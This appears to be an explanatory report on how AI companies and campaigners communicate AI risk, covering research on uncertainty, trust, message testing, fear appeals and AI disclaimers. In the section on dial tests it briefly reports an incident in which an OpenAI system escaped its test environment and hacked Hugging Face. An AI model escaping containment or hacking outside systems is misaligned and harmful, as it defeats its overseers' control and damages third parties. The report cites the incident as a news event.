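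The comparison between diet and AI has an important weakness. Contradictory headlines about coffee give opposite answers to the same question, whether it is good for a person's health. "AI could kill everyone" and "AI could make everyone rich" describe two possible futures, and someone can consistently think that both are possible. Musk's estimate of a 10% or 20% chance of the end of humanity leaves at least 80% for everything else. The nutrition findings probably apply only to listeners who think the two messages about AI contradict each other.

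Brodeur and colleagues found one sign that information about AI can unsettle people in a similar way. Participants rated how well informed they were about AI and the environment on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average was about 49. Every message, whether good or bad news, lowered that rating by 4 to 5 points. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that participants had not reconciled AI's energy use with its potential to save energy. However, feeling less informed after learning something can be a healthy correction, so the drop is not evidence of lost trust.

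### Stated uncertainty

Company leaders who mention both outcomes are in effect admitting that they do not know how AI will turn out. Scientists and officials often fear that admitting uncertainty makes them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested whether that fear is justified in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), which reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website.

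In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, the number of tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text gave an official estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work. One group read only that figure. A second also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated how uncertain the figure was and how much they trusted it and its source.

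The table pools the four online experiments and shows the change, in standard deviations, that each way of admitting uncertainty caused compared with giving the number alone.

| Outcome | Numerical range | Statement in words |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

People noticed the uncertainty and, reasonably, trusted the figure a little less when they saw a range. They trusted the people behind the figure about as much as before. A vague verbal statement of uncertainty reduced trust more. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest this may be because a precise range makes an admission of uncertainty look less like incompetence.

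The result held outside the laboratory. In October 2019, visitors to the BBC News website saw one of three versions of an article on unemployment, and 1,531 of them answered questions about it. Readers of the version with a range (3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%") thought the figure less certain, but did not trust the figure or the statisticians any less. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people and found that a range slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in the source.

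This held even for migration, which divides British opinion. In one experiment, people with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figures less to begin with, but reacted to the stated uncertainty the same way everyone else did. The result is encouraging for AI, on which people have also already taken sides.

Still, findings about unemployment figures may not apply to AI. Van der Bles and colleagues studied uncertainty about present facts, which more data could reduce. They distinguish this from uncertainty about the future, which people generally dislike when they have to make decisions. One of their ranges was wide, a fall in UK unemployment of between 17,000 and 215,000 people, but forecasts about AI range from the end of disease to human extinction. The source was also a civil servant or statistician with no obvious stake in the answer. Readers on the BBC site rated the statisticians'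 trustworthiness above 5 out of 7, a level of trust that few AI executives enjoy.

An average effect near zero can also hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of this research, describes studies in which officials gave ranges for environmental health risks. Between 25% and 49% of participants took the range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. An AI leader who admits uncertainty may therefore gain trust with some listeners and lose it with others.

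### Warnings as confession and as marketing

People tend to believe a speaker who says something damaging to their own interests. A car dealer who points out that the brakes are worn is probably telling the truth, since the dealer loses money by mentioning it. Warnings from AI companies seem similar at first, because they invite regulation and may alarm investors. A company that saw no danger would have reason to keep quiet.

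The Business Times notes that sceptics have dismissed AI companies' warnings as attempts to advertise the power of their products and to present themselves as the best stewards of the technology. Both readings can be partly right, because a warning can be sincere and also good for business.

One way to tell a sincere warning from marketing is to look at what the speaker risks or gives up by making it. When Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, he added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", which limits what Anthropic would give up. His promise to give outside evaluators desks, badges and laptops in the company's offices is riskier, because they could find something embarrassing and report it. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic before making his accusations, which is hard to explain as marketing for the company.

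No experiment on AI appears to have compared a warning from a speaker who loses by giving it with the same warning from a speaker who gains. Brodeur and colleagues attributed their messages to either a scientist or a journalist, and the choice affected only one of many outcomes, a preference about fridges. But neither speaker was selling AI. AI specialists may also start with less credibility than other experts. A study published in June 2025 found that Americans see AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, according to the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center.

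The companies reply that the risks and the benefits are both real. In the September essay, Amodei wrote that his desire to achieve the benefits was "undimmed", but that the world would get them only if companies built the technology in the right way. On this reading, the two messages don't contradict each other, because prosperity and catastrophe are both possible outcomes, depending on whether the work goes well or badly.

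A listener who accepts that reply, and agrees that both futures are possible, can still ask why anyone who sees a 25% chance of disaster is building the technology. Altman told *Fortune* that it was "unacceptable" to be taking something like a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade. Amodei's answer is that if American companies held back in the belief that China would do the same, and China did not, China could gain geopolitical dominance. Whether that answer restores trust depends on how likely the listener thinks a sincere company would be to act this way.

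### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule shows how a reasonable listener might combine a company's warnings with its conduct. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the listener starts with a 50% belief that the company is sincere about safety. The listener thinks a sincere company has a 60% chance of issuing a public warning and an insincere one has a 30% chance, because some insincere companies see an advantage in warning the public.

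1. The company issues a warning. The chance that it is sincere and warns is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The chance that it is insincere and warns is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The belief in its sincerity rises to 0.30 / 0.45, or about 67%.
2. The company then keeps racing to build more powerful systems. The listener thinks a sincere company would do this with probability 0.2 and an insincere one with probability 0.8. The two chances are now 0.67 × 0.2 = 0.13 and 0.33 × 0.8 = 0.27. The belief falls to 0.13 / 0.40, or about 33%.

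The warning helped, because a listener who had heard only about the racing would have ended lower, at 20%. But the listener who heard both still ends up less trusting than at the start, and may feel that the warning made things worse.

The calculation is easier with odds, which are the probability that the company is sincere divided by the probability that it is insincere. The odds start at 1. Each piece of evidence multiplies them by the probability that a sincere company would produce it, divided by the probability that an insincere one would. The table changes one assumption at a time.

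| What the listener assumes | Warning multiplies odds by | Racing multiplies odds by | Final belief in sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original numbers | 2 | 1/4 | 33% |
| Insincere companies warn just as often as sincere ones (0.6) | 1 | 1/4 | 20% |
| Sincere companies often race because their rivals do (0.6) | 2 | 3/4 | 60% |
| A sincere company that had given a warning would almost never race (0.05) | 2 | 1/16 | 11% |

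The critics who call warnings marketing assume something like the second row, where a warning is worthless as evidence. The companies are asking the public to accept the third row. Only the last row supports the strong version of the claim about mixed messages, that a warning combined with racing leaves trust lower than racing alone would. With these numbers, that happens when the listener thinks a sincere company that had given a warning would race less than 10% of the time, which means seeing the racing as hypocrisy and not merely as a bad sign.

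Prosperity messages hardly matter in this calculation because nearly every company, sincere or not, promises that its product will do good. The promise therefore multiplies the odds by about 1. If the example is roughly right, sending two messages that seem to contradict each other damages trust less than a gap between what a company says and what it does.

The example covers only sincerity, which is one part of trust. A sincere company might still be unable to control what it builds, and a listener who believes its warning has a new reason to doubt its competence. That listener would then think the company more honest but be less willing to rely on it. This would fit the September 2026 polls, in which many Americans thought the leaders were sincere but distrusted them anyway.

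### Holding both views at once

People may also hear both messages, believe both and feel no confusion. Surveys have found this kind of ambivalence for years. In *Whose AI?*, Bao, Krause and colleagues (2022) applied latent class analysis, which sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers, to a nationally representative survey of 2,700 Americans and found five groups. One saw more risks than benefits, one saw slightly more benefits than risks, and the other three saw similarly high, moderate or low levels of both. The researchers call the group that saw high levels of both "ambivalent". Their paper came out in May 2022, before ChatGPT and before company leaders signed the Statement on AI Risk, so the mixed messages of 2023 and later cannot have created this group.

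People have remained ambivalent about AI. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and found that they saw both risks and benefits in AI, much as in its 2022 report. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reports that many respondents agreed with both hopeful and fearful views. GovAI's overview of earlier polls describes the same mix of views in the US and the UK.

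Part of the explanation may be that people think of different things when they consider AI. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, a newsletter article based on responses from 500 American adults, distinguishes people who judge AI as useful tools from people who judge its effects on society. Someone can like the program that corrects their spelling and still worry about what the industry will do to jobs and privacy. For that person, a prosperity message and a warning are about different subjects, so neither undermines the other.

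These surveys covered risks and benefits but not how people felt about holding both views, so they don't rule out confusion among ambivalent people. They also provide little evidence about trust. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a study of university students, offers some limited evidence. Students who saw AI's effect on society as mainly positive gave ChatGPT an average trust score of 3.55, compared with 3.10 for those who saw it as negative and 3.02 for those who saw it as both positive and negative.

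If students averaged their hopes and fears, the ambivalent ones should have scored about 3.3, but they scored about the same as the negative ones, as though only their fears counted. The 0.08-point gap between the two groups is far too small to suggest that holding both views lowers trust more than holding only negative ones. Students who already distrusted ChatGPT may also have been more likely to see the technology's bad side, so the scores cannot show that mixed views lowered trust.

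## Which warnings lead people to act?

Warnings about harms close to daily life, such as lost jobs, danger to children or damage to the environment, did better than warnings of extinction in the main message tests of 2025 and 2026. Most of these tests recorded which messages people found compelling or what they said they would do. Few counted signatures, emails or donations, and none was designed to measure trust in AI.

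Most campaigners want people to sign a petition, write to a politician or vote. Someone who trusts AI companies to manage the danger has little reason to do any of those things, so a campaign may have to lower trust in the companies to succeed. Three days after Amodei's essay of September 2026, the campaign strategist Chris Rose urged governments to halt the building of data centres rather than settle for voluntary measures that the companies would define themselves (*A Strategic Opportunity On AI*, 2026). Readers who agree will trust the companies less, and whether that is a mistake depends on how the companies behave.

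### Wide support, low priority

Campaigners in the United States rarely need to persuade people to support AI regulation. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports a 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters in which 59% to 78% supported oversight of AI, depending on the wording. The institute campaigns for such oversight, but a clear majority supported it even under the least popular wording.

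AI has low salience, meaning that people don't rank it high among the problems they think important. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Politicians can safely ignore a view that voters hold but don't vote on, which gives well-organised interests such as AI companies more influence over the result. In late 2026, *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, still described AI as an issue on which large majorities want more caution but which few people treat as a top priority.

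### How the 18 messages ranked

For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Philip Trippenbach of the Seismic Foundation and three colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find which warnings would raise AI's salience. They used 18 short messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

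They used maximum difference scaling, in which people repeatedly pick the best and worst of a few options. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most and the least compelling. A simple way to score a message is:

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown

1. The survey showed messages 1,063 × 15 × 4 = 63,780 times.
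2. Dividing by 18 gives about 3,540 showings for each message.
3. Suppose, to invent an example, that people picked one message as the most compelling 1,240 times and as the least compelling 530 times. Its score is (1,240 − 530) / 3,540, or +0.20.

Scores run from −1 to +1, and a message would score about 0 if people picked at random. Making people choose between messages has an advantage over asking them to rate each one from 1 to 5, because many people give everything a 4.

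Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about inequality and mental health scored lower, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, and its highest rank was fourth out of six, among people aged 18 to 24.

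Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons for this. According to terror management theory, people who are reminded of their own death cling to their existing beliefs and push the reminder away. People also underestimate exponential growth, so a story in which AI improves itself within months feels unrealistic. Finally, people engage more with information they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

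They acknowledge that no experiment has tested these mechanisms on warnings about AI, and their results fit some of them better than others. Avoidance of death can't be the whole explanation, because messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also kill people in enormous numbers, did better than messages about inequality and mental health. In focus groups, people discussing children also kept returning to two teenagers, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, who killed themselves after long exchanges with chatbots. The idea that people respond to what they can picture in their own lives fits the results better, since most people have had a job or know a child.

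#### What the researchers wanted the ranking for

Trippenbach and colleagues say they wrote the paper to help build a public movement. They think mobilising people around jobs and children would push politicians towards safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, all of which could also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They admit this could fail if politicians stop at easy measures, such as age limits on chatbots.

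At least one narrow campaign has led to a broad law. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 essay by a technology founder, traces the UK's Online Safety Act to the death of Molly Russell, a British teenager whose father campaigned over the harmful material that Instagram had shown her. The law went well beyond that case, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. But this example was chosen because it succeeded, so it is weak evidence of how often narrow campaigns lead to broad laws.

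### What the ranking does not show

Every question in the survey produced one "most compelling" and one "least compelling" answer, so the scores of all 18 messages must average about zero. The scores therefore rank the messages but don't measure how much effect any of them has. Jobs would have come first even if none of the messages persuaded anyone to act, and some theme had to come last even if all six would have led people to call a politician.

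The researchers also did not ask what people believed before and after reading. A message can be less compelling than others and still change minds. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about existential threats changed people's views without consistently reducing their concern about immediate harms, so campaigners may lose little by using both kinds of warning.

Choosing a message as the one most likely to make you act is also very different from acting. In the focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. Similarly, the pessimistic speech in Battiston and colleagues' experiment made more people want politicians to intervene, but did not clearly make them more willing to sign a petition.

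Three messages per theme are too few to judge a theme reliably. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made a user "doubt what's even real anymore", did so badly that it pulled the theme's average from zero to below zero. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, another test of stories about AI risk, the most compelling story was a hypothetical one about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. The other stories came from real news reports. A vivid message about catastrophe can evidently be more compelling than a dull one about the present, so part of the difference between themes may come from how the messages were written.

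The date of the test matters as well. Trippenbach and colleagues suspected that security worries in the news had raised the scores for weapons of mass destruction. By the same reasoning, existential risk might have scored higher after September 2026, when company leaders' warnings led the news. In the polls that followed, however, Americans still worried more about immediate harms. Nobody appears to have repeated the test since.

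### Tests that came closer to action

The British research group Social Change Lab described a "mobilization gap" between the many people who worry about AI and the few who do anything about it in its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. It planned to give randomly chosen groups texts about different harms and see whether readers would sign a petition or join a campaign, rather than just ask them to choose between messages.

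The trial ran in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. The account in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives the results as an index of willingness to act:

| Harm | Willingness to act (index) |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

Extinction also came last in the British test, which used a different method, so the result is harder to dismiss as a quirk of the American test. Jobs did much worse than in the American ranking. The environment was the strongest subject in Britain, but Trippenbach and colleagues had not included it in the American test. The index compares harms with one another, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act.

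More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the trial. This is the best evidence here that reading about AI can lead directly to an action, though a small one. The figure covers all participants, so we can't tell from it whether readers of the environmental text signed more often than readers of the extinction text. If 25% of one group signed and 30% of another, researchers would need about 1,250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Two groups of that size would make up more than two-thirds of the whole sample.

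Social Change Lab also found that anger was the only emotion that predicted willingness to act. People were more willing to act on harms happening now and on harms to others they feel responsible for. The link with timing calls for caution, because forecasts of earlier job losses barely changed the policies people supported in Menon and Zhang's experiment. According to UC Merced, the researchers think this challenges the assumption that immediate threats mobilise people. People may respond differently to a harm that has already happened than to a forecast of one coming soon.

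Climate campaigners have tested many more messages, with modest results. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* tested ten well-known strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none increased donations to environmental causes. If people respond similarly to messages about AI, a single text may change the attitudes they report without increasing their donations.

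#### A real incident

In July and August 2026, the firm Engagious tested longer scripts on small groups of American conservatives and liberals, who turned a dial up or down as they listened to show which moments appealed to them. In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

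In July, OpenAI's system escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The full story emerged before the second round, and Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a plain account of the incident. Most participants had not heard about it, and many were horrified. Risks that had sounded like scaremongering in the first round now seemed plausible to them.

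The firm recommends raising topics in a fixed order, starting with current problems involving jobs and children, then the Hugging Face incident, then catastrophe, and finally specific laws. It also tested a prosperity message, but participants did not believe its promises about health, food production and the economy.

These findings are useful for generating ideas but are weak evidence, because Engagious didn't assign people to the two scripts at random and changed several things between the rounds. For example, the second script also admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which may have disarmed sceptics by itself. Participants recorded their reactions with dials and talked, but they didn't have to take any action afterwards. Still, the comparison suggests that people will take an extinction warning more seriously when they can see a small version of the danger in the news.

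### The case for saying it plainly

Many people who fear extinction think campaigners should say so, whatever the message tests show. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares argues that listeners will find the subject embarrassing if the speaker seems embarrassed by it, and are more likely to see extinction as an obvious and serious threat if the speaker treats it as one. A written message in an online survey doesn't convey a speaker's manner, so a survey could underrate a warning that works in conversation. Estimates of the risk did rise among Kestin and Soares's audience at Harvard after an hour of plain talk, although that audience was already unusually worried.

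Soares's argument also has some support from lawmakers. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), briefs politicians on extinction "without mincing words". Its *2025 Impact report* records more than 200 parliamentarians briefed in little over a year, and more than 110 British lawmakers in a coalition that recognises superintelligence as a national security threat. Parliamentarians later tabled an amendment on catastrophic AI risk.

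Members of the public who signed up to ControlAI's mailing list won much less support from lawmakers than its face-to-face briefings did. The evaluation *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that British subscribers sent over 10,000 emails to politicians and journalists. It credits those emails with the support of about five to ten parliamentarians, or roughly one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Extinction warnings did lead these subscribers to act, but ControlAI has no comparison group of lawmakers who heard about jobs instead, and signing a statement commits a politician to very little. The results show that plain warnings can win over some lawmakers, which is a different task from drawing people to a protest.

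Plain warnings about AI have drawn few people to protests. About 300 people came to the largest protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, in London in February 2026. A march against the AI race in San Francisco the next month drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* contrasts the London protest with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison is unfair because signing a petition takes much less time than marching.

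Campaigners who worry about extinction have split over what to put in their advertisements. The Future of Life Institute wants to prohibit superintelligence and organised a 2025 petition for a ban, but its $8 million American campaign of February 2026 hardly mentioned the subject. *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026) describes one advertisement about whether children will still grow up with human friends and teachers, and another celebrating the hands that built America.

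In November, Soares's institute took the opposite course with a video about superintelligence threatening everything people love. A critic who posts on the forum LessWrong as rcc supported the idea of a campaign but thought this video would persuade few newcomers. In *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026) pointed out that the video never defines superintelligence or explains why it would kill anyone, so all its emotion goes into convincing viewers that extinction is bad, which they already believed. Another user replied that plenty of people already distrust AI companies and know the idea. Neither had data on how viewers reacted.

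This criticism concerns how someone makes the warning, so it is not an argument against plain speaking. A warning can be blunt and still explain how the disaster would happen. The message tests mostly compared single sentences, which leave no room for an explanation, and a warning about extinction needs one more than a warning about unemployment does.

### Fear with something to do

Research on fear appeals, messages that try to change behaviour by frightening people, suggests another reason why extinction warnings do badly. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed that people who see a frightening message first decide whether the threat is serious and could affect them. If so, they ask whether anything would reduce it and whether they could do that themselves. They tend to act when both answers are yes. When they feel threatened but helpless, they try to reduce their fear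 instead, by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated.

In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 127 papers on fear appeals, with more than 27,000 participants. On average, frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by about 0.3 standard deviations. The effect was larger when the message told people what they could do, and when it asked for a single act instead of a lasting habit. They found no circumstances in which fear reliably backfired, which counts against the view that reminders of death make people reject a warning. Most of this research concerns health, where people can usually protect themselves with something like a vaccine or a screening test, but they have no similarly simple way to protect themselves from AI.

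According to Witte, "AI could kill everyone" describes a huge threat but gives listeners nothing to do. The Pennsylvania data centre was a much smaller threat, but residents could sign a petition and officials could refuse permission. Campaigners have begun to attach requests to the larger warning too. On 3 October 2026, a group of online video makers, supported by the Center for AI Safety, asked their followers to sign a call for a global slowdown through international agreements. The group has more than 300 million subscribers in total, though people who follow several of its members are counted more than once. 80,000 Hours lists seven projects for worried readers, starting with telling friends and family, and advises them to pick one and begin that week.

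The nearest real-world example is the People's Emergency Briefing, a 50-minute climate campaign film that community groups in the UK have shown since spring 2026, usually followed by a discussion of what people could do locally. The film is designed to balance urgency with hope. *How the People’s Emergency Briefing turns environmental concern into civic action* (2026), by CAST, a British centre for research on climate and society, reports that the share of attendees who were extremely worried about climate change rose from 68% to 83%. Of those who answered the survey within 80 minutes of the start, 59% intended to contact a politician, compared with 74% of those who answered more than two hours after the start.

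The people who stayed for the discussion were probably keener to begin with, so the event may not account for all of the 15-point gap. CAST also found that each additional screening in a constituency was associated with 17% higher odds, in any given week, that its MP would sign the campaign's call. Five additional screenings would roughly double the odds (1.17⁵ ≈ 2.2). But campaigners may have organised more screenings where the MP was already sympathetic.

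Telling people what to do only helps if they think it will work, and for AI that usually requires trusting a government. In the dial tests, conservatives accepted specific measures, such as a "kill switch" for AI in a crisis, more readily than "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals expected companies to break the rules or officials to enforce them badly, and one woman asked Engagious "Who's regulating the regulators?" A campaign that teaches people to distrust AI companies still has to persuade them that someone else can be relied on to control those companies.

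## What kind of communication earns well-founded trust?

Communication earns well-founded trust when it leads people to rely more on systems and companies that deserve it and less on those that don't. The best-tested way to do this for AI is to explain specific risks with examples. In an experiment on AI health information, such explanations lowered trust more than the usual notice that "AI can make mistakes", especially among people who knew little about AI. Evidence on other techniques is weaker and often comes from fields other than AI.

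Average trust is therefore the wrong measure of success. A better one is how much more people trust a reliable system than an unreliable one:

R = T(reliable) − T(unreliable)

T is average trust on a scale from 1 to 7, and R is the gap. The table uses invented numbers to show how three messages could affect it.

| Message | Trust in a reliable system | Trust in an unreliable system | Average trust | R |
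|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Reassuring advertisement | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Vague warning | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Explanation of the faults to look for | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The advertisement raises average trust without helping anyone tell the two systems apart. The explanation lowers average trust but doubles R. Most experiments on communication about AI show everyone the same system, so they can measure average trust but not R.

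### Specific explanations and generic warnings

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared a generic disclaimer with detailed descriptions of risk. The study recruited 500 American adults on Prolific and preregistered its hypotheses. Everyone saw the same five conversations in which a chatbot answered health questions about topics such as arthritis and loneliness. For 116 people, the only warning was the line "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of the chat window. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each with a named risk, a short explanation, an example of a bad answer and the reason it was bad. In one example, a user wrote "my partner and I" and the chatbot assumed the partner was a husband.

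Afterwards, participants rated 11 statements about trust from 1 to 5, including whether they would act on the chatbot's advice and share details of a health problem with it. The average rating was 3.13 with the disclaimer and 2.73 with the cards, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. If you picked one person from each group at random, the person who saw only the disclaimer would be more trusting about 62% of the time.

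Cards about health risks lowered trust by 0.26 standard deviations more than cards about general risks, even though both sets used health examples. Adding an explanation of why language models make such mistakes lowered it by another 0.21, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.071).

Zhou and colleagues expected the cards to make people more confident about when to use a chatbot, but the cards did not. Confidence averaged 3.97 out of 5 with the disclaimer and 3.85 with the cards, a difference well within what chance could produce. Many participants wrote that they should check important information, but they rarely said what they would check or how. The cards also made people less willing to use chatbots for medical questions, but did not change their preference for chatbots as emotional company.

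The best sign that the cards improved people's judgement is that they lowered trust most among people who knew less about language models. Among people who saw only the disclaimer, those who knew least trusted the models most, so the cards brought the less knowledgeable closer to the better informed. This pattern is tentative, because Zhou and colleagues measured knowledge with two quiz questions, and the result (p = 0.033) was one of at least ten similar tests. Better-informed people could also be wrong about how far to trust a chatbot.

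The experiment has other limits. The cards differed from the disclaimer in length, prominence and detail, and participants had to wait five seconds before leaving each card, so part of the effect may come from making people stop and read. All the examples showed bad answers, which would probably lower trust in even a very good chatbot. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether people could tell good answers from bad ones, so the experiment can't show whether R rose.

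Generic disclaimers can even backfire. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study of disclaimers in finance, medicine and AI-generated information, found that some participants took an AI disclaimer as a sign that the system was honest and self-aware, and trusted it more. It also found evidence that people skip standard notices, as they skip banner advertisements. A vague warning about catastrophe could similarly lead listeners to trust the speaker for being candid while teaching them nothing about the danger, though nobody seems to have tested this.

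### Stating the other side

A two-sided message states the case against its own conclusion as well as the case for it. This seems to help only when the speaker answers the opposing case. In 1999, persuasion researcher Daniel O'Keefe combined the available experiments and found that, on subjects other than advertising, people found messages that answered the other side more credible and more persuasive than one-sided messages. Messages that only mentioned the other side were no more credible than one-sided messages and were less persuasive. Mike Allen, another communication researcher, had reported the same pattern for persuasiveness in 1991.

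In advertising, by contrast, a message that admitted a drawback without answering it was more credible than a one-sided message and about as persuasive. Audiences probably expect advertisements to hide drawbacks, so an admission surprises them.

The benefit disappears when researchers analyze both types of two-sided message together. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, pooled 107 comparisons with 20,111 participants and found an average correlation of −0.002 between two-sidedness and persuasion, which is practically zero. The prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall, ran from −0.28 to +0.27. A two-sided message could therefore do about 0.6 standard deviations worse or better than a one-sided one.

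A chief executive who says that AI may cure cancer and may also kill everyone mentions both sides without answering either. O'Keefe's results suggest that the speaker should also explain why the company is building the technology despite the danger. However, these experiments did not concern AI catastrophe, and they measured persuasion or credibility, which are only part of trust. A skilful speaker can answer an objection convincingly and still be wrong, so the technique also works for companies that don't deserve trust.

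### Numbers and their limits

Van der Bles and colleagues found that official statisticians lost almost no trust when they gave a numerical range, but lost more when they said only that a figure might be higher or lower. Zhou and colleagues cite research suggesting that showing uncertainty can work for AI systems too. When people could see how confident a system was in an answer, their trust better matched its accuracy and they over-relied on it less often.

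Health communicators have learned to present risks in absolute terms, such as a rise from 1 case to 2 in every 1,000 people, because "twice the risk" sounds alarming however rare the illness is. But this requires counting the cases. Zhou and colleagues point out that people can ask a chatbot anything, so nobody can say reliably how often its answers cause harm. They instead recommend showing people where harm is likely to arise.

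The risk of human extinction can't be estimated by counting past cases, because there are none. A leader who puts the risk at 10% is reporting a judgement, and the figure looks more precise than it is. It would be more honest to give a range, say whose judgements it covers and admit that other experts disagree. It is not known whether this would preserve trust as well as a range around an unemployment figure does.

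### Disclosing the use of AI

People say they want to know when they are dealing with AI. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey report *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (Gillespie et al., 2025), 86% agreed that news and social media companies need to make sure people can detect AI-generated content. Yet people often have less trust in those who disclose that they use AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, with more than 5,000 participants. Trust fell by 16% among students who learned that a professor used AI for grading, by 18% among investors when a firm's advertisements disclosed AI use, and by 20% among clients when graphic designers disclosed using it.

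Softer wording, such as saying that a person had checked the AI's work, did not prevent the fall in trust. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell less among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it still fell. They attribute the fall to a lack of legitimacy, meaning that people see using AI as an improper way to do the job.

Other experiments found smaller or mixed effects:

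- In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, a one-line notice on news articles left trust about where it was with no notice. A detailed notice made no difference to political articles but lowered trust in lifestyle articles by about 8%, from 9.94 to 9.18 on the study's index (*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026)).
- In a nationally representative British experiment, an AI label made an article about public policy seem less accurate but had little effect on the three other outcomes. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) also reports that the label had less effect on people whom the researchers had first made more aware of AI writing tools.
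- Readers of research abstracts with no disclosure speculated about whether AI had written them. A disclosure ended the speculation and made the abstracts seem more trustworthy, according to a study that *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes.

It is unclear whether people are right to lose trust when they learn that AI was used. An AI label describes how a text was produced, not whether it is correct, so a reader who trusts an accurate article less because of the label is not responding to an error. But a student might reasonably think that a professor who lets AI do the grading is taking less care, and in that case the student's loss of trust is based on real evidence about the professor.

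Someone who hides AI use also risks discovery, and trust fell most when a third party exposed the AI use. Suppose disclosure lowers trust by 18% and exposure lowers it by 30%, the second figure being invented. Concealment then loses less trust on average only if the chance of discovery is below 60% (18/30). A company could use this calculation to decide whether concealment is in its interest, but trust that depends on concealment is not well founded even if nobody ever finds out.

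The same trade-off applies to companies that admit to dangers. Schilke told Ober that the penalty for what a person reveals can outweigh the benefit of being transparent. A company that announces a serious safety failure should expect to lose trust, because the failure is evidence that the public should take into account.

### Independent speakers and public participation

Many people distrust AI executives, which seems a good reason to choose independent speakers, but in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment it hardly mattered whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. Universities and healthcare institutions came first when the Melbourne survey asked whom people trusted to use AI in the public interest, though trusting a university to use AI well is different from believing what its scientists say about extinction.

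The source of a message can also matter less over time. In what psychologists call the sleeper effect, a message from a distrusted source persuades little at first but more later, because people remember the argument better than the reason to doubt it. In their meta-analysis, Kumkale and Albarracín found that this happened when both the arguments and the reason for doubt were strong at first. The effect was stronger when people learned of the reason for doubt after the message.

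Listeners may forget a speaker's financial interest in AI while remembering the promise or warning. This is a problem for well-founded trust because the interest is relevant evidence. Journalists and event organisers could reduce the risk by stating the speaker's interests before quoting the speaker. Naming the sources of information in a message also makes it slightly more persuasive, according to O'Keefe and Hoeken, who found an average correlation of 0.07 across 13 studies.

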